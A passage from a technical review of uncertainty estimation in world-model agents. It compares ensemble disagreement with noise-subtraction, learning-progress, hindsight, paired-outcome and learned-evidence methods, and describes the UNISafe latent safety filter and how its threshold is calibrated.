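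Sekar and colleagues justify the reward as an estimate of information gain, which is the mutual information from the entropy split. But Plan2Explore's networks predict only a mean, and the derivation assumes the same fixed noise variance for every prediction. The average member entropy is then constant, so maximising the information gain means maximising the total entropy. That entropy has no convenient formula, but it is large when the predicted means are far apart, so Plan2Explore uses the variance of those means instead.

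The fixed variance matters when some places are noisier than others. If the agent's uncertainty about a mean is Gaussian with variance $v$, and the noise in each outcome is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$, one observation provides $\tfrac12\ln(1+v/\sigma^2)$ nats of information about the mean. For $v = 0.01$, that is 0.35 nats when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, but only 0.005 nats when the standard deviation is 1. Plan2Explore gives the same reward in both cases, although an observation in the quieter place provides about 70 times as much information.

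Sekar and colleagues note that the method still applies when the noise varies, because it then measures information about the mean. This is true in the limit, where both rewards reach zero, but before then the method overvalues noisy places. Their 20 test tasks came from the DeepMind Control Suite, whose standard tasks are almost deterministic, so the results provide little evidence of how long the overvaluation lasts.

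### Noisy averages take longer to learn

Disagreement declines slowly because the variance of the ensemble members' estimates is $\sigma^2/n$ when each member estimates the mean outcome from its own $n$ samples. The average squared prediction error is $\sigma^2 + \sigma^2/n$. The table compares a noisy spot (standard deviation 1) with a quiet one (standard deviation 0.1).

| Visits | Prediction error, noisy spot | Disagreement, noisy spot | Disagreement, quiet spot |
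|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 1.001 | 0.001 | 0.00001 |

Disagreement at the noisy spot takes 1,000 visits to fall to the level it reaches at the quiet spot after ten, because ten times the standard deviation requires a hundred times the visits. Resampling one shared set of recordings produces about the same variance as using separate samples.

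A neural network also learns about one place from data on similar places, so $n$ is not just the number of visits, but disagreement still depends on the noise. For a linear model with $p$ weights fitted to $n$ recordings, the average variance of the fitted values over those recordings is $p\sigma^2/n$. A more flexible model therefore needs more data to reach the same agreement.

This disagreement reflects real ignorance, because the networks' estimates of the mean are still inexact and more data would improve them. But the ignorance is fairly harmless, since after 100 visits to the noisy spot the typical error in the estimated mean is 0.1, while the outcomes vary by about 1. Dividing the disagreement by the noise variance gives $1/n$ in both places, which is a better measure of familiarity. The Jensen–Rényi divergence makes roughly this correction, but Plan2Explore's reward does not.

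Training can also stop disagreement from declining. Suppose a member stores its estimate as a single number and, after each new outcome, moves it a fixed fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards that outcome. Recent outcomes then always count for more than old ones, and the variance of the estimate settles at $\alpha\sigma^2/(2-\alpha)$. With $\alpha = 0.01$, this equals the variance of an equally weighted average of 199 outcomes. If the members process their data in different orders, they will continue to disagree by about that much. This part of the disagreement comes from the training method, and gradually reducing the learning rate would remove it.

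### The encoder changes during training

While an RSSM is still training, the ensemble has to predict the output of a changing encoder. Burda and colleagues explain that a curiosity reward changes over time both because the predictor improves, which is the purpose of the method, and because learned features change, which they recommend minimizing. Random features avoid the second problem because they are fixed from the start. This may partly explain why random features worked so well in those experiments, but they can also leave out important information.

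When the encoder changes, every member's old predictions become slightly wrong, and the members may adapt at different speeds. The resulting disagreement does not reflect how well the data cover the environment. A change in the encoder's scale also affects disagreement. If the same difference between two images is represented by numbers twice as large, the variance of the predictions quadruples once the members have adapted.

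This is an artefact too, and freezing the encoder removes it. The uncertainty-aware safety filter by Seo and colleagues avoids it by training its ensemble only after the RSSM has finished training. But even with a frozen encoder, disagreement doesn't measure novelty. Khan and Šiljak tested world models with frozen features and concluded that disagreement estimates how difficult a prediction is.

The encoder also determines how much noise the ensemble has to predict. The KL penalty discourages the encoder from storing unpredictable details, but *StarWM* (2026) argues that the penalty cannot remove the pressure to encode them. A large screen of static covers many pixels, so some of the static may end up in the same latent vector as useful information. An ensemble that predicts image embeddings may have to predict even more noise. The KL penalty applies to the latent and not directly to the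 embedding, so the embedding can contain noise that the latent omits.

### The targets may be random samples

Many ensembles predict the next latent instead of the image embedding. Berger and colleagues use such predictors, and *SENSEI* (2025), an exploration method built on an RSSM, averages the ensemble's variance over the dimensions of the latent state. If the training target is a sample from the posterior, it contains randomness that the model has added. The total variance of the target is then

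$$\mathrm{Var}[z'] = \mathrm{Var}\big[\text{posterior mean}\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\text{posterior variance}\big].$$

The second term can be positive even if the world is completely deterministic and the camera is perfect.

DreamerV3's settings show how large this sampling noise can be. With 32 variables of 32 categories each, the 1% uniform mixture limits even the most confident posterior to a probability of 99.03% for each variable's favoured category. A sample sets one category of each variable to 1 and the rest to 0. Summed over its categories, each variable's variance is 0.019, which gives the whole latent a variance of 0.62. A fair coin toss that switches one variable between two categories adds only 0.5. Even in a perfectly predictable world, the ensemble may therefore have to average out more noise from the model's own sampling than a real coin toss would cause.

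More data reduces the disagreement this causes, at the usual rate of $1/n$, but the disagreement is still an artefact, because the networks are learning to average out random numbers that the model generated. Training them on the posterior's probabilities or its mean would remove this source of target noise, and so would training them to predict the image embedding, which is a fixed function of the image. Liu, Peng and colleagues compared the random latent, the deterministic memory and the embedding as targets in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* and found that the embedding performed best. They don't explain why, but less noise in the target is one possible reason.

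### Random events create new combinations

The noise affects the networks' next input as well as the outcome they predict. After the television changes channel, the latent state contains a picture that the agent may never have seen, and the networks have to predict what follows from it.

An environment can easily have more possible states than any dataset can cover. Ten boxes on a warehouse floor, each in one of eight orientations, have more than a billion arrangements, and a million recordings would cover less than 0.1% of them. If something turns the boxes at random, a robot will almost always face an arrangement it has not seen, and its networks may disagree every time. Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, built grid worlds with randomly placed walls and moving balls partly to study whether a novelty reward could distinguish something new from another random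 arrangement of familiar objects.

This disagreement reflects real ignorance, since the training data do not contain the combination. The ignorance may matter for one task and not for another, even though the disagreement score is the same for both. If a robot only has to drive past the boxes, their orientation is irrelevant, and a model that had learned this would make the same prediction for every arrangement. If the robot has to push one of the boxes, an unusual arrangement could jam them together in a way that the training data do not cover.

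Random transitions can also carry an agent to places it rarely visits. Gusts of wind that usually move a drone by a few centimetres may occasionally push it into a corner of the room that the recordings barely cover. Disagreement there reflects a real lack of data, so a warning is useful. Averaging this kind of disagreement away along with the artefacts would make a safety filter worse.

### Tests in Dreamer agents

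Researchers have rarely measured ensemble disagreement directly in an RSSM with added noise. They have mostly measured how well the agents perform, which is only indirect evidence about disagreement.

The closest test comes from *CIG* (Joseph, Fechner and colleagues, 2026), which compared seven exploration methods on the same DreamerV2 agent, changing only the reward and training each method with five random seeds. In three of the tasks, the agent navigated grid-world rooms with obstacles such as locked doors. In a second version of each task, some actions also triggered random distractions in the agent's observations. The methods without an ensemble fell to almost no successes in these versions, while Plan2Explore and the paper's own ensemble-based method continued to succeed throughout training. One of the methods that failed was APT, which rewards the agent for visiting varied states.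 APT had been the best method in one of the mazes without distractions, with about twice as many successes as the paper's method.

This is good evidence that disagreement works much better than other novelty signals in a noisy RSSM. It doesn't show that disagreement fell to zero at the source of the noise, because an agent can keep exploring as long as disagreement there is lower than disagreement about unexplored rooms.

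Hou and colleagues found a larger effect on disagreement itself, but in a simpler model without an RSSM. Their agent controlled a car in a valley, and they measured the share of 100 combinations of position and speed it visited. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra control that, when set above zero, froze the car and replaced the observation with random numbers. An agent rewarded for ensemble disagreement visited 91% of the combinations without the noise and 61% with it. For an agent rewarded for prediction error on learned features, the share fell from 91% to 13%.

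Some of the ensemble's decline is unrelated to its reward. An agent that set the extra control at random would freeze the car about half the time, so it would explore less even if the noise did not attract it. The comparison with prediction error is more informative because both agents had the same handicap. It suggests that disagreement avoids most of the trap.

Other experiments added randomness to Dreamer agents but did not measure ensemble disagreement. Becker and Neumann compared rewards under noisy actions, and the Atari benchmark STORI compared predicted variances. Mantiuk and colleagues trained a DreamerV3 agent on a grid with slippery ice, using a reward they call information gain. This reward is the KL divergence from the posterior to the prior, computed after the observation arrives, and it differs from the information gain that Plan2Explore estimates. For a fair coin toss, an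 ideal prior gives even odds and the posterior identifies the side that came up, so the reward is one bit no matter how many tosses the agent has seen. It therefore behaves like a prediction error, and results obtained with it provide little evidence about ensembles.

### Opposite effects on explorers and safety filters

If disagreement stays high in a familiar, noisy place, an explorer keeps going there and a safety filter keeps the robot away. The explorer's mistake partly corrects itself, because more visits lower the disagreement. Suppose a robot has driven through a noisy corridor 100 times, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the disagreement is therefore 0.01. If an explorer keeps returning, the disagreement will fall to 0.001 after 1,000 visits. A filter with a threshold of 0.001 blocks the corridor, so the robot collects no more data there and the corridor remains blocked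 until someone overrides the filter or records more data.

A filter also needs a more accurate signal than an explorer does. Plan2Explore's success in noisy grid worlds required only that unexplored places rank above noisy ones. A filter compares each score with a threshold, so the absolute size of the disagreement matters too. Noise throughout the environment may add a similar amount to every action's score. An explorer can still choose between the actions because their order hardly changes, but all of the scores may exceed the filter's threshold.

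Exploration can have worse consequences than wasted time. Mantiuk and colleagues tested a version of the icy grid in which the agent kept exact counts of each transition instead of learning a latent model. An agent seeking information gain explored most thoroughly, but it often died because it repeatedly slid into lava while trying to learn the exact odds of slipping on the ice.

Liu and colleagues use disagreement both to reward exploration and to determine which latent rollouts their agent may learn from. The agent is built on DreamerV3 and has five networks that predict the next image embedding. Disagreement is the variance of their predictions. The agent uses it to select rollouts in three steps.

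1. For each step of the imagined future, the method keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the disagreement. Disagreement normally grows as a rollout gets longer, so a single limit for all steps would penalise the later ones.
2. It flags a state whose disagreement is more than two standard deviations above the mean for that step.
3. It discards a rollout if at least a quarter of its states are flagged.

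After 100,000 training steps in a driving simulator, the agent travelled an average of 502 metres, compared with 391 for the standard DreamerV3. Its total crash intensity was higher (3,064 against 2,449), but about the same per metre driven. On six simulated control tasks, its average score rose from 457 to 608. In the driving tests, exploration and filtering each helped on its own, and the combination worked best.

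Liu and colleagues say their signal is robust to randomness because the ensemble learns to agree on the distribution of a random outcome. Their networks predict only a single value, so they can agree only on its mean. That would still make the disagreement disappear eventually, but they report no experiments that add noise to test how quickly.

If the disagreement persisted, the effect would depend on how common the noise was. Suppose that at some step of the imagined future a share $q$ of the states are noisy and have a disagreement of 1, while the rest have none. The mean is $q$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, so the method flags the noisy states only if

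$$1 > q + 2\sqrt{q(1-q)},$$

which means that $q$ must be less than one fifth. When noise is rare, the method tends to discard the rollouts that contain a lot of it, and the agent gets less practice at dealing with it. When noise is common, these rollouts pass the filter and the agent earns an exploration reward for them, so it learns to seek the noise out.

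## Estimating the reducible part without ensemble disagreement

An ensemble multiplies the compute needed for training, and in noisy places its members may need a lot of data before they agree. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2022) raises the opposite worry, that large networks in an ensemble often settle on the same outputs too early. Several methods therefore estimate reducible uncertainty without ensemble disagreement. Most of them come from research on exploration, where an agent can calculate its reward after seeing what happened. A safety filter has to judge an action before the robot takes it, so a method that solves the noisy television problem may still be useless to a filter.

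### Subtracting the predicted noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues proposed in 2021 that an agent should predict how noisy an outcome will be and subtract that noise from its prediction error. Their network predicts a mean $\hat\mu$ and a variance $\hat\sigma^2$ for each pixel of the next image $s'$. It learns both from the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{(s'-\hat\mu)^2}{2\hat\sigma^2} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\ln\hat\sigma^2.$$

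The network can reduce the loss from a large error by predicting a large variance, but the logarithmic term in the loss increases with that variance. The curiosity reward is $(s'-\hat\mu)^2 - \eta\,\hat\sigma^2$, averaged over the pixels.

One test of the noise-subtracting reward used grid worlds with four and six rooms, where an otherwise useless action, the "noisy television", filled about half of the next observation with random numbers. When the television was available, an agent rewarded for raw prediction error visited far fewer states, but the noise-subtracting agent was hardly affected. In *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders*, the television was an extra action that replaced the game screen with random photographs. Two stronger curiosity methods beat the noise-subtracting agent without the television but did worse than that agent when it was available.

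These results are weaker evidence of separation than they look. For an average squared error $e$, the loss is smallest when $\hat\sigma^2 = e/\lambda$. With $\lambda = \eta = 1$, the reward for familiar noise averages zero, as it should. But the video-game agents used $\eta = 2$, which makes the average reward $-e$ and gave them a reason to avoid the television rather than just ignore it. The grid-world agents used $\lambda = 0.1$, which makes the best-fitting variance ten times the error. Their reward could not fall below zero, so it would be zero almost everywhere the network had trained.

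The subtraction can also remove error that isn't noise. The fitted variance includes error from any rule the network hasn't yet learned, just as it includes an ensemble's shared bias, so the reward can be zero even where most of the error is reducible. In unfamiliar places, the network has to extrapolate the variance, and Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that the reward may become less reliable as the agent moves further into them.

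The method has a more basic problem when used in a safety filter, because the prediction error isn't known until after the robot acts. The filter could substitute the error that the model expects, but that is $\hat\sigma^2$, so subtracting $\hat\sigma^2$ would always give zero.

### Measuring learning progress

An agent can also check whether its errors are shrinking. Mavor-Parker and colleagues trace this idea to Schmidhuber, and Hou and colleagues developed it into learning progress monitoring, a method that works in cycles.

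1. The agent predicts each next observation with its current model and records the logarithm of the mean squared error, $\varepsilon$.
2. An error model $g$ learns to predict, from the observation $o$ and the action $a$, how large $\varepsilon$ was before the latest update of the main model.
3. The agent's reward is the expected old error minus the actual new one, $r = g(o,a) - \varepsilon$.

At a source of pure noise, the errors before and after an update are equally large on average, so the average reward is close to zero from the start. If an update halves the error in a quiet place from 0.25 to 0.125, the reward is about $\ln 2 = 0.69$. With a noise variance of 1, the same improvement reduces the total error from 1.25 to 1.125, and the reward is only 0.11. The logarithm therefore gives less weight to progress in noisy places, much as the Jensen–Rényi divergence gives less weight to disagreement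 there.

Hou and colleagues describe the reward as a monotone indicator of information gain. Their theorem assumes that the likelihood depends on the model's weights only through the logarithm of the squared error, scaled by a constant $c$. Under this assumption, the reward is at least the information gain divided by $c$, and, under a further condition, the reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. Neither result shows that a transition with a higher reward also has a higher information gain.

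The experiments support the method as a way to explore. On the noisy digit test, its rewards for predictable and random digits both reached zero after about 150 training steps, compared with about 400 for noise subtraction. In a 3D maze with 2,176 places to visit, the agent reached 1,434 when one wall displayed static and 1,340 when an idle action replaced the camera image with a random photograph, the best results of any method compared. Without noise, a method that rewards distance from recently visited states reached the most places, 1,276.

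In the car-and-valley task, noise reduced coverage from 91% to 61% for the ensemble and from 77% to 67% for learning progress. The six-point gap between them with noise is small compared with the variation between the five runs (a standard deviation of 15 points for learning progress). Noise subtraction reached only 33% coverage without noise and 13% with it. Learning progress also had the highest score in four of six Atari comparisons, and noise changed its scores by less than 5%.

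However, the method cannot compute the reward for a state that the robot has never visited, because the reward depends on $\varepsilon$, which can be calculated only after the outcome is observed. The error model $g$ can predict an error for any state and action, but for an unvisited state this prediction is an extrapolation and still includes the noise. On the first visit, the reward may have the wrong sign. If $g$ corresponds to a squared error of 0.1 and the actual error is 1, the reward is −2.3, although the agent has just found something new.

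A lack of learning progress does not show that a place is familiar. Errors stop falling when the model has learned everything there, when only noise is left, or when no new data arrive. A filter that blocks a corridor prevents new data from being collected there. With a fixed dataset, a designer could compare successive checkpoints on held-out recordings to see where training still helps. Once training ends, progress is zero everywhere, including in places the recordings never covered.

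### Explaining the outcome in hindsight

Jarrett and colleagues reward an agent for outcomes that it cannot reconstruct in hindsight. They motivate this with a bet on a hidden die. Someone who bets on a six and loses could not have predicted the loss, but can afterwards infer that the die showed a number from one to five, which together with the rules explains the result completely. Someone who doesn't know the rules could not explain the loss even afterwards.

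One network, the generator, sees the state $x$, the action $a$ and the actual next state $x'$, and produces a hindsight latent $z$. Another, the reconstructor $f$, has to recover $x'$ from $x$, $a$ and $z$. With a weight $w$ on the reconstruction error, the reward is the average of

$$w\,\big\|x' - f(x,a,z)\big\|^2 \;+\; \log\frac{p(z \mid x,a)}{p(z)}.$$

The logarithm is there to stop the generator from copying $x'$ into $z$, which would make every reconstruction perfect and remove all curiosity. On average, it measures how much $z$ depends on the state and action, and training pushes it towards zero. Suppose a car flips one steering command in ten. A good hindsight latent is "the command was flipped", which is independent of the command and still determines the outcome once the rules are known. "The car turned left" is a poor one because it depends on the command. An RSSM's posterior is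 also inferred from the outcome, but the KL penalty pulls it towards a prior that depends on the memory and the action.

If $w$ is large enough, the reward is at least the KL divergence from the true distribution of next states to the learned one. The reward falls to zero on visited transitions once the networks are optimally trained, provided they can represent the true dynamics. The practical version estimates the dependence using another network, a critic that picks the right latent out of a batch of $K$. That estimate cannot exceed $\log K$ and tends to be too low, so the guarantee doesn't carry over to it directly.

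Jarrett and colleagues added hindsight to BYOL-Explore, an existing curiosity method, and compared the two versions in a maze with four checkpoints. Randomly drifting blocks kept the original agent from exploring much beyond the second checkpoint, while the hindsight agent explored the whole maze. The hindsight agent also explored the whole maze when random pixels were overlaid on a quarter of the frames, and when choosing to do nothing triggered those pixels. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with many rooms to discover, they made the game randomly repeat some of the agent's previous actions. Without any reward from the game, the original method made no progress, and the hindsight version found most of the rooms. The two did equally well when the game was deterministic. All these results come from three runs per setting.

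Their results on *Bank Heist* are harder to interpret. In this game, banks reappear at random places whenever the getaway car leaves a maze and re-enters it, creating a natural noisy television. Jarrett and colleagues use the game score to measure exploration, and the hindsight agent scored far higher. But Mavor-Parker and colleagues had found that an agent caught in this trap can score well because banks sometimes reappear underneath its car. Their noise-subtracting agent covered more of the maze but scored worse. A high score in this game is therefore poor evidence that an agent has avoided the trap.

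Computing the hindsight latent requires the outcome, so a filter cannot calculate this reward for a proposed action. Drawing $z$ at random would produce a range of possible next states, as an RSSM's prior does, but would not show whether data support them. Jarrett and colleagues also point out that the reconstructor need not be accurate for arbitrary latents. The method could be used to check recorded transitions, or each step after the robot has taken it, for outcomes that the model still cannot explain.

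### Comparing two outcomes of the same situation

Single outcomes alone cannot show whether a broad prediction reflects noise or ignorance. Suppose one bag contains only fair coins, while in another bag half the coins have two heads and half have two tails. If each coin is tossed once, about half the tosses from each bag land heads, however many coins are tossed. A model that learns from these tosses and cannot tell the coins in a bag apart can do no better than predict even odds for both bags. A model that could recognise each coin would always be right about the second bag, but even odds would still be its best prediction for the first. Tossing each coin twice reveals the difference, because the two results always match in the second bag but match only about half the time in the first.

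| Bag | Two heads | One of each | Two tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coins | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Two-headed and two-tailed coins | 50% | 0% | 50% |

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, turn this into a training method. They cite Barber's result that, with only one outcome per input, nobody can in general tell how close a prediction is to the true probabilities without making assumptions about those probabilities. The usual assumption is that similar inputs have similar outcomes, so neighbouring recordings can be used in place of repeats of the same input. Ensembles also rely on this assumption and can become confidently wrong where it fails.

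Their network instead learns to predict pairs of independent outcomes for the same input. They compare this to letting a student look at someone else's answer: an expert gains nothing from looking. If $p(y)$ is the predicted probability of an outcome and $p(y \mid y)$ is its probability after the network has seen that same outcome once, the epistemic variance is

$$V(y) = p(y)\,\big(p(y \mid y) - p(y)\big).$$

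For heads from a fair coin, the variance is $0.5 \times (0.5 - 0.5) = 0$. For the other bag, one head guarantees another, so it is $0.5 \times (1 - 0.5) = 0.25$. If the network's predictions of pairs are calibrated, $V$ equals the average squared gap between the predicted and true probabilities. If $V = 0.0005$, for example, the true probability is within 0.1 of the prediction for at least 95% of such inputs.

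Johnson and colleagues tested the method on small photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people, so they could compare estimated errors with actual ones. In a harder version of the task, they added classes and scrambled the centre of each image. For an accurate method, the two numbers in each pair of columns would be equal.

| Method | Standard: estimated | Standard: actual | Harder: estimated | Harder: actual |
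|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Best network trained on pairs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's actual error nearly tripled on the harder task, but its estimate did not change. The test images came from the same source as the training images, so this is strong evidence that pairs are useful on familiar kinds of input.

In an experiment closer to a robot's problem, a network learned to imitate experts crossing a frozen lake. The experts always knew which patch was unsafe, but the network could see the patch in only half of the episodes. Suppose that a shortcut is safe in three quarters of the episodes in which the network cannot see the patch, and that experts take it 40% of the time when it is safe. The network gives the shortcut a probability of 0.3. If the network is then shown one expert taking the shortcut, it raises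 the probability to 0.4, because the expert's choice shows that the shortcut is safe. The ratio $0.3/0.4 = 0.75$ leaves a 25% chance that no expert would take the shortcut. Johnson and colleagues rejected paths for which this figure exceeded 5%, and their agent then chose safe routes around the lake when it could not see the patch.

The unsafe patch was the same for both experts in a pair, which affects what the method counts as reducible. If a robot looks twice at the same coin under a cup, the two outcomes always match, so uncertainty about the hidden side counts as reducible. That uncertainty would count as noise if the robot instead paired two different coins whose cups look the same from above. The designer therefore has to decide which hidden conditions to hold fixed within a pair before collecting the data.

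Repeating a situation exactly is difficult for a robot. An ordinary recording captures each situation once, and high-dimensional camera images almost never repeat exactly. A simulator can save a state and run from it twice, but in the real world someone would have to restore the objects, the robot's speed and even the amount of oil on the spatula. Pairing similar recordings avoids this work, but the two outcomes may then differ only because their situations did, which brings back the assumption that pairs were meant to replace.

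The network can be trained on an existing dataset that contains pairs, and once trained it can estimate $V$ before an action. Its estimates have no guarantee in places where no pairs were recorded. In a language experiment by Johnson and colleagues, the corresponding confidence ratio, which should never exceed 1, occasionally reached 10,000 or more on malformed text unlike the training data.

### Learning an amount of evidence

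The Lucid World Model doesn't need pairs or an ensemble. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, modify the prior of a world model with categorical latents so that it outputs an amount of evidence as well as a prediction. For each latent variable with $K$ categories, the network produces a non-negative number $e_i$ for every category. With $S$ for their sum and a constant $W$, usually 2, the doubt and the predicted probabilities are

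$$u = \frac{W}{W+S}, \qquad p_i = (1-u)\,\frac{e_i}{S} + \frac{u}{K}.$$

If the evidence were a count of past outcomes, such as 6, 2 and 0 for three categories, the doubt $u$ would be $2/(2+8) = 0.2$. An untried action would have a doubt of 1. DreamerV3's 1% uniform mixture has the same form with $u$ fixed at 0.01, which is equivalent to having 198 past observations of every transition, even one the model has never encountered.

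The model adds the evidence from each new observation to the evidence behind its prediction, $e_{\text{post}} = e + e_{\text{obs}}$. Adding 4, 0 and 0 to the example lowers the doubt to 0.14. The doubt depends only on the total evidence, so adding 0, 0 and 6 would lower it further, to 0.125, even though that observation contradicts the prediction.

During training, the usual loss fits the probabilities, while a regulariser pulls the evidence for every transition towards zero. Wen and colleagues intend the recorded transitions to keep the evidence high where there is data, and the regulariser to remove it elsewhere. In a latent rollout, they convert each step's uncertainty into a trust factor and multiply these factors, so an uncertain step lowers the trust in all later steps.

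They tested two recurrent base models, DreamerV3 and R2-Dreamer, and two that use transformers, EMERALD and OC-STORM. They compared the doubt with seventeen other signals, including entropy, dropout and several ensembles. Each of the two tests used eleven of these signals.

The test after observation used a maze room that had been closed during training, and measured how well each signal separated images of that room from familiar images.

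| Base model | Doubt (AUC) | Best other signal (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| R2-Dreamer | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| EMERALD | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| OC-STORM | 0.82 | 0.75 |

The test before acting is more relevant to a safety filter. Wen and colleagues replaced the actions in latent rollouts with random ones and divided each signal's new value by its value under the original actions. The doubt had the highest ratio in all sixteen combinations of base model and task. For DreamerV3, its ratio ranged from 1.30 to 2.33, while the ratio for disagreement among five prediction networks stayed between 0.91 and 1.04. But these ratios don't measure detection directly. A signal that always rises from 100 to 103 would separate random actions from the original ones perfectly, yet have a ratio of only 1.03.

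A further experiment tested whether the signal identifies bad predictions. On three control tasks, the researchers discarded the fifth of imagined steps that the signal rated least trustworthy, comparing only steps at the same depth in a rollout. This reduced prediction error on the remaining steps by up to 23%, while discarding steps by entropy barely reduced it on two of the tasks. In another test, the signal triggered an alarm before each of twenty falls by a simulated running robot, while entropy did not trigger one before any of them.

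Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, argue that a network cannot learn to measure its own ignorance by minimising a loss on observed outcomes. To express ignorance, the network makes a second-order prediction, which is a distribution over possible probabilities. Outcomes provide feedback about the probabilities, but the data contain no true level of ignorance to compare with the second-order prediction. If the loss averages over that distribution, the network minimises it by concentrating the distribution on a single value, however little data it has. A regulariser prevents this, but the reported uncertainty then depends on the regulariser's weight.

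They demonstrated the problem with a fair coin. The table gives the entropy of the best second-order prediction, where 0 means complete certainty about the coin's probability of heads and 9.97 means complete ignorance.

| Regulariser weight | 10 tosses | 1,000 tosses | 100,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 4.9 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 9.6 | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 8.2 | 4.9 |

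Without a regulariser, the prediction is completely certain after ten tosses. With a regulariser weight of 10, the prediction is as uncertain after 100,000 tosses as it is after 1,000 tosses with a weight of 0.1. Bengs and colleagues prove that the common losses fail in the first way when the weight is too small and in the second when it is too large. A follow-up, *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), concludes that no meaningful loss of this kind seems to ensure that a learner's output faithfully represents its epistemic uncertainty.

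Wen and colleagues answer part of this objection. Their loss compares outcomes only with the average prediction $p$, so it neither forces the evidence towards certainty nor determines the amount of evidence, since many amounts give the same $p$. The regulariser therefore selects the smallest amount that can produce the prediction. They prove that the regulariser's weight adds only a small excess to the doubt, and that this excess shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of recordings, so the doubt depends much less on an arbitrary setting than in the coin experiment.

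But the remaining doubt depends on the noise. In their analysis, the doubt cannot fall below $K$ times the probability of the least likely category in the distribution that the network has to match. For example, suppose two transitions each have eight recordings and three possible outcomes. If the first transition's outcomes occurred 6, 2 and 0 times, counting gives a doubt of 0.2, and the trained value is about 0.24 with a regulariser weight of 0.1. If the second's occurred 4, 2 and 2 times, counting still gives 0.2, but the trained doubt is at least 0.8. For a uniformly random outcome, the trained doubt stays at 1 however many recordings there are, because the network can predict even odds without any evidence.

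How much this matters depends on how the encoder uses its categories. A coin toss that switches a latent variable between two of its 32 categories leaves the other 30 unlikely, so the doubt can still become small. Static that spreads over all 32 would keep it high. Wen and colleagues show that the doubt can be used to detect unfamiliar transitions, but they report no experiment that adds randomness to a familiar situation, so their results don't show how often familiar noise would keep the doubt high.

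### Requirements of the five methods

| Method | What it needs | Before acting? | From fixed recordings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracting predicted noise | the outcome and a reliable noise estimate | no | yes, for recorded transitions |
| Learning progress | the outcome and errors from successive versions of the model | no | only by comparing training checkpoints |
| Hindsight | the outcome and a latent independent of state and action | no | yes, for recorded transitions |
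| Paired outcomes | two outcomes from each training situation | yes | yes, if the recordings include pairs |
| Learned evidence | categorical latents and a regulariser on the evidence | yes | in principle, since training needs only recorded transitions |

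## Treating only the reducible part as a hazard in a safety filter

UNISafe is the most direct attempt to build the distinction between environmental randomness and model ignorance into a latent safety filter. Seo and colleagues developed it in 2025 to address failures like that of the simulated car whose rollout jumped from an unrecorded hazard to a safe spot. It treats a transition as a hazard if the networks in an ensemble disagree about it, but not merely because they all predict a wide spread of outcomes.

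### How UNISafe works

Seo and colleagues build the filter in five stages.

1. They train an RSSM and a failure classifier on recordings whose steps carry the label "safe" or "failed", and then freeze the RSSM.
2. They train a separate ensemble of small networks on the same recordings. Each network takes the current latent and the action, and outputs a mean and a variance for every coordinate of the next latent.
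3. They score each transition by the Jensen–Rényi divergence (JRD) of these predictions, which measures disagreement relative to the predicted noise.
4. They use held-out recordings to choose a threshold $\epsilon$ for the score.
5. They train the safety value and the fallback controller on latent rollouts of up to 20 steps for a simulated car and 30 for robot arms.

The last stage replaces the classifier's margin $\ell(z)$ with an augmented one. If $u$ is the JRD of the transition that led to the latent $z$, the new margin is

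$$\tilde\ell(z,u) = \min\big\{\ell(z),\; \kappa\,(\epsilon - u)\big\},$$

where the positive constant $\kappa$ puts the two parts on a comparable scale. For example, take $\kappa = 1$, $\epsilon = 0.5$ and a latent that looks safe, with $\ell = 0.8$. A transition with a JRD of 0.1 gets a margin of 0.4 and counts as safe. If the JRD is 0.7, the margin is −0.2 and the transition counts as a failure, although the predicted image shows nothing wrong.

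The score depends on the current latent and the action, not on the predicted latent alone. An RSSM tends to predict familiar-looking states even when its input is unfamiliar, as it did when the car jumped to safety. Checking only the predicted state could therefore miss that the input was unfamiliar.

At run time, the filter overrides a proposed action if its JRD exceeds $\epsilon$ or if the safety value of the predicted next state is too low. If even the fallback controller's action has a JRD above $\epsilon$, an extended version of the filter stops the robot so a person can help. In a demonstration with a block tower, this version kept working when the target block had a new colour, but halted when the whole image looked very different from the training data.

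### Why the ensemble is separate

Earlier methods trained several copies of the transition model inside the RSSM. Seo and colleagues give four reasons for not doing so. The encoder changes throughout training, and the spread of the random latent is a poor measure of the noise in the world. The transition model learns by matching distributions, which makes the usual way of training an ensemble hard to apply. Copying a large world model also takes a lot of computing resources. Their separate networks need 2 to 4 gigabytes of graphics memory, and the whole prediction takes less than a tenth of a second.

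Some earlier methods avoid the training problem by picking one copy at random at each step. In the car experiment, this approach classified states less accurately than UNISafe (balanced accuracy of 0.91 versus 0.94).

A separate ensemble measures its own ignorance, which may differ from the RSSM's. Its networks could agree about a transition that the RSSM predicts badly, or disagree about one that the RSSM predicts well. Seo and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

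### Calibrating the threshold

The threshold comes from conformal calibration, applied to whole trajectories because the steps within one recording depend on each other. For each of $N$ held-out trajectories, Seo and colleagues find the score $Q$ that all but a share $\alpha_{\text{trans}}$ of its steps stay below. They then sort these $N$ scores and set $\epsilon$ to the one in position

$$\big\lceil (1-\alpha_{\text{cal}})(N+1) \big\rceil,$$

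counting from the smallest.

| Task | Calibration trajectories | $\alpha_{\text{cal}}$ and $\alpha_{\text{trans}}$ | Position of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated car | 500 | 5% | 476th |
| Block plucking | 100 | 5% | 96th |
| Jenga | 30 | 10% | 28th |

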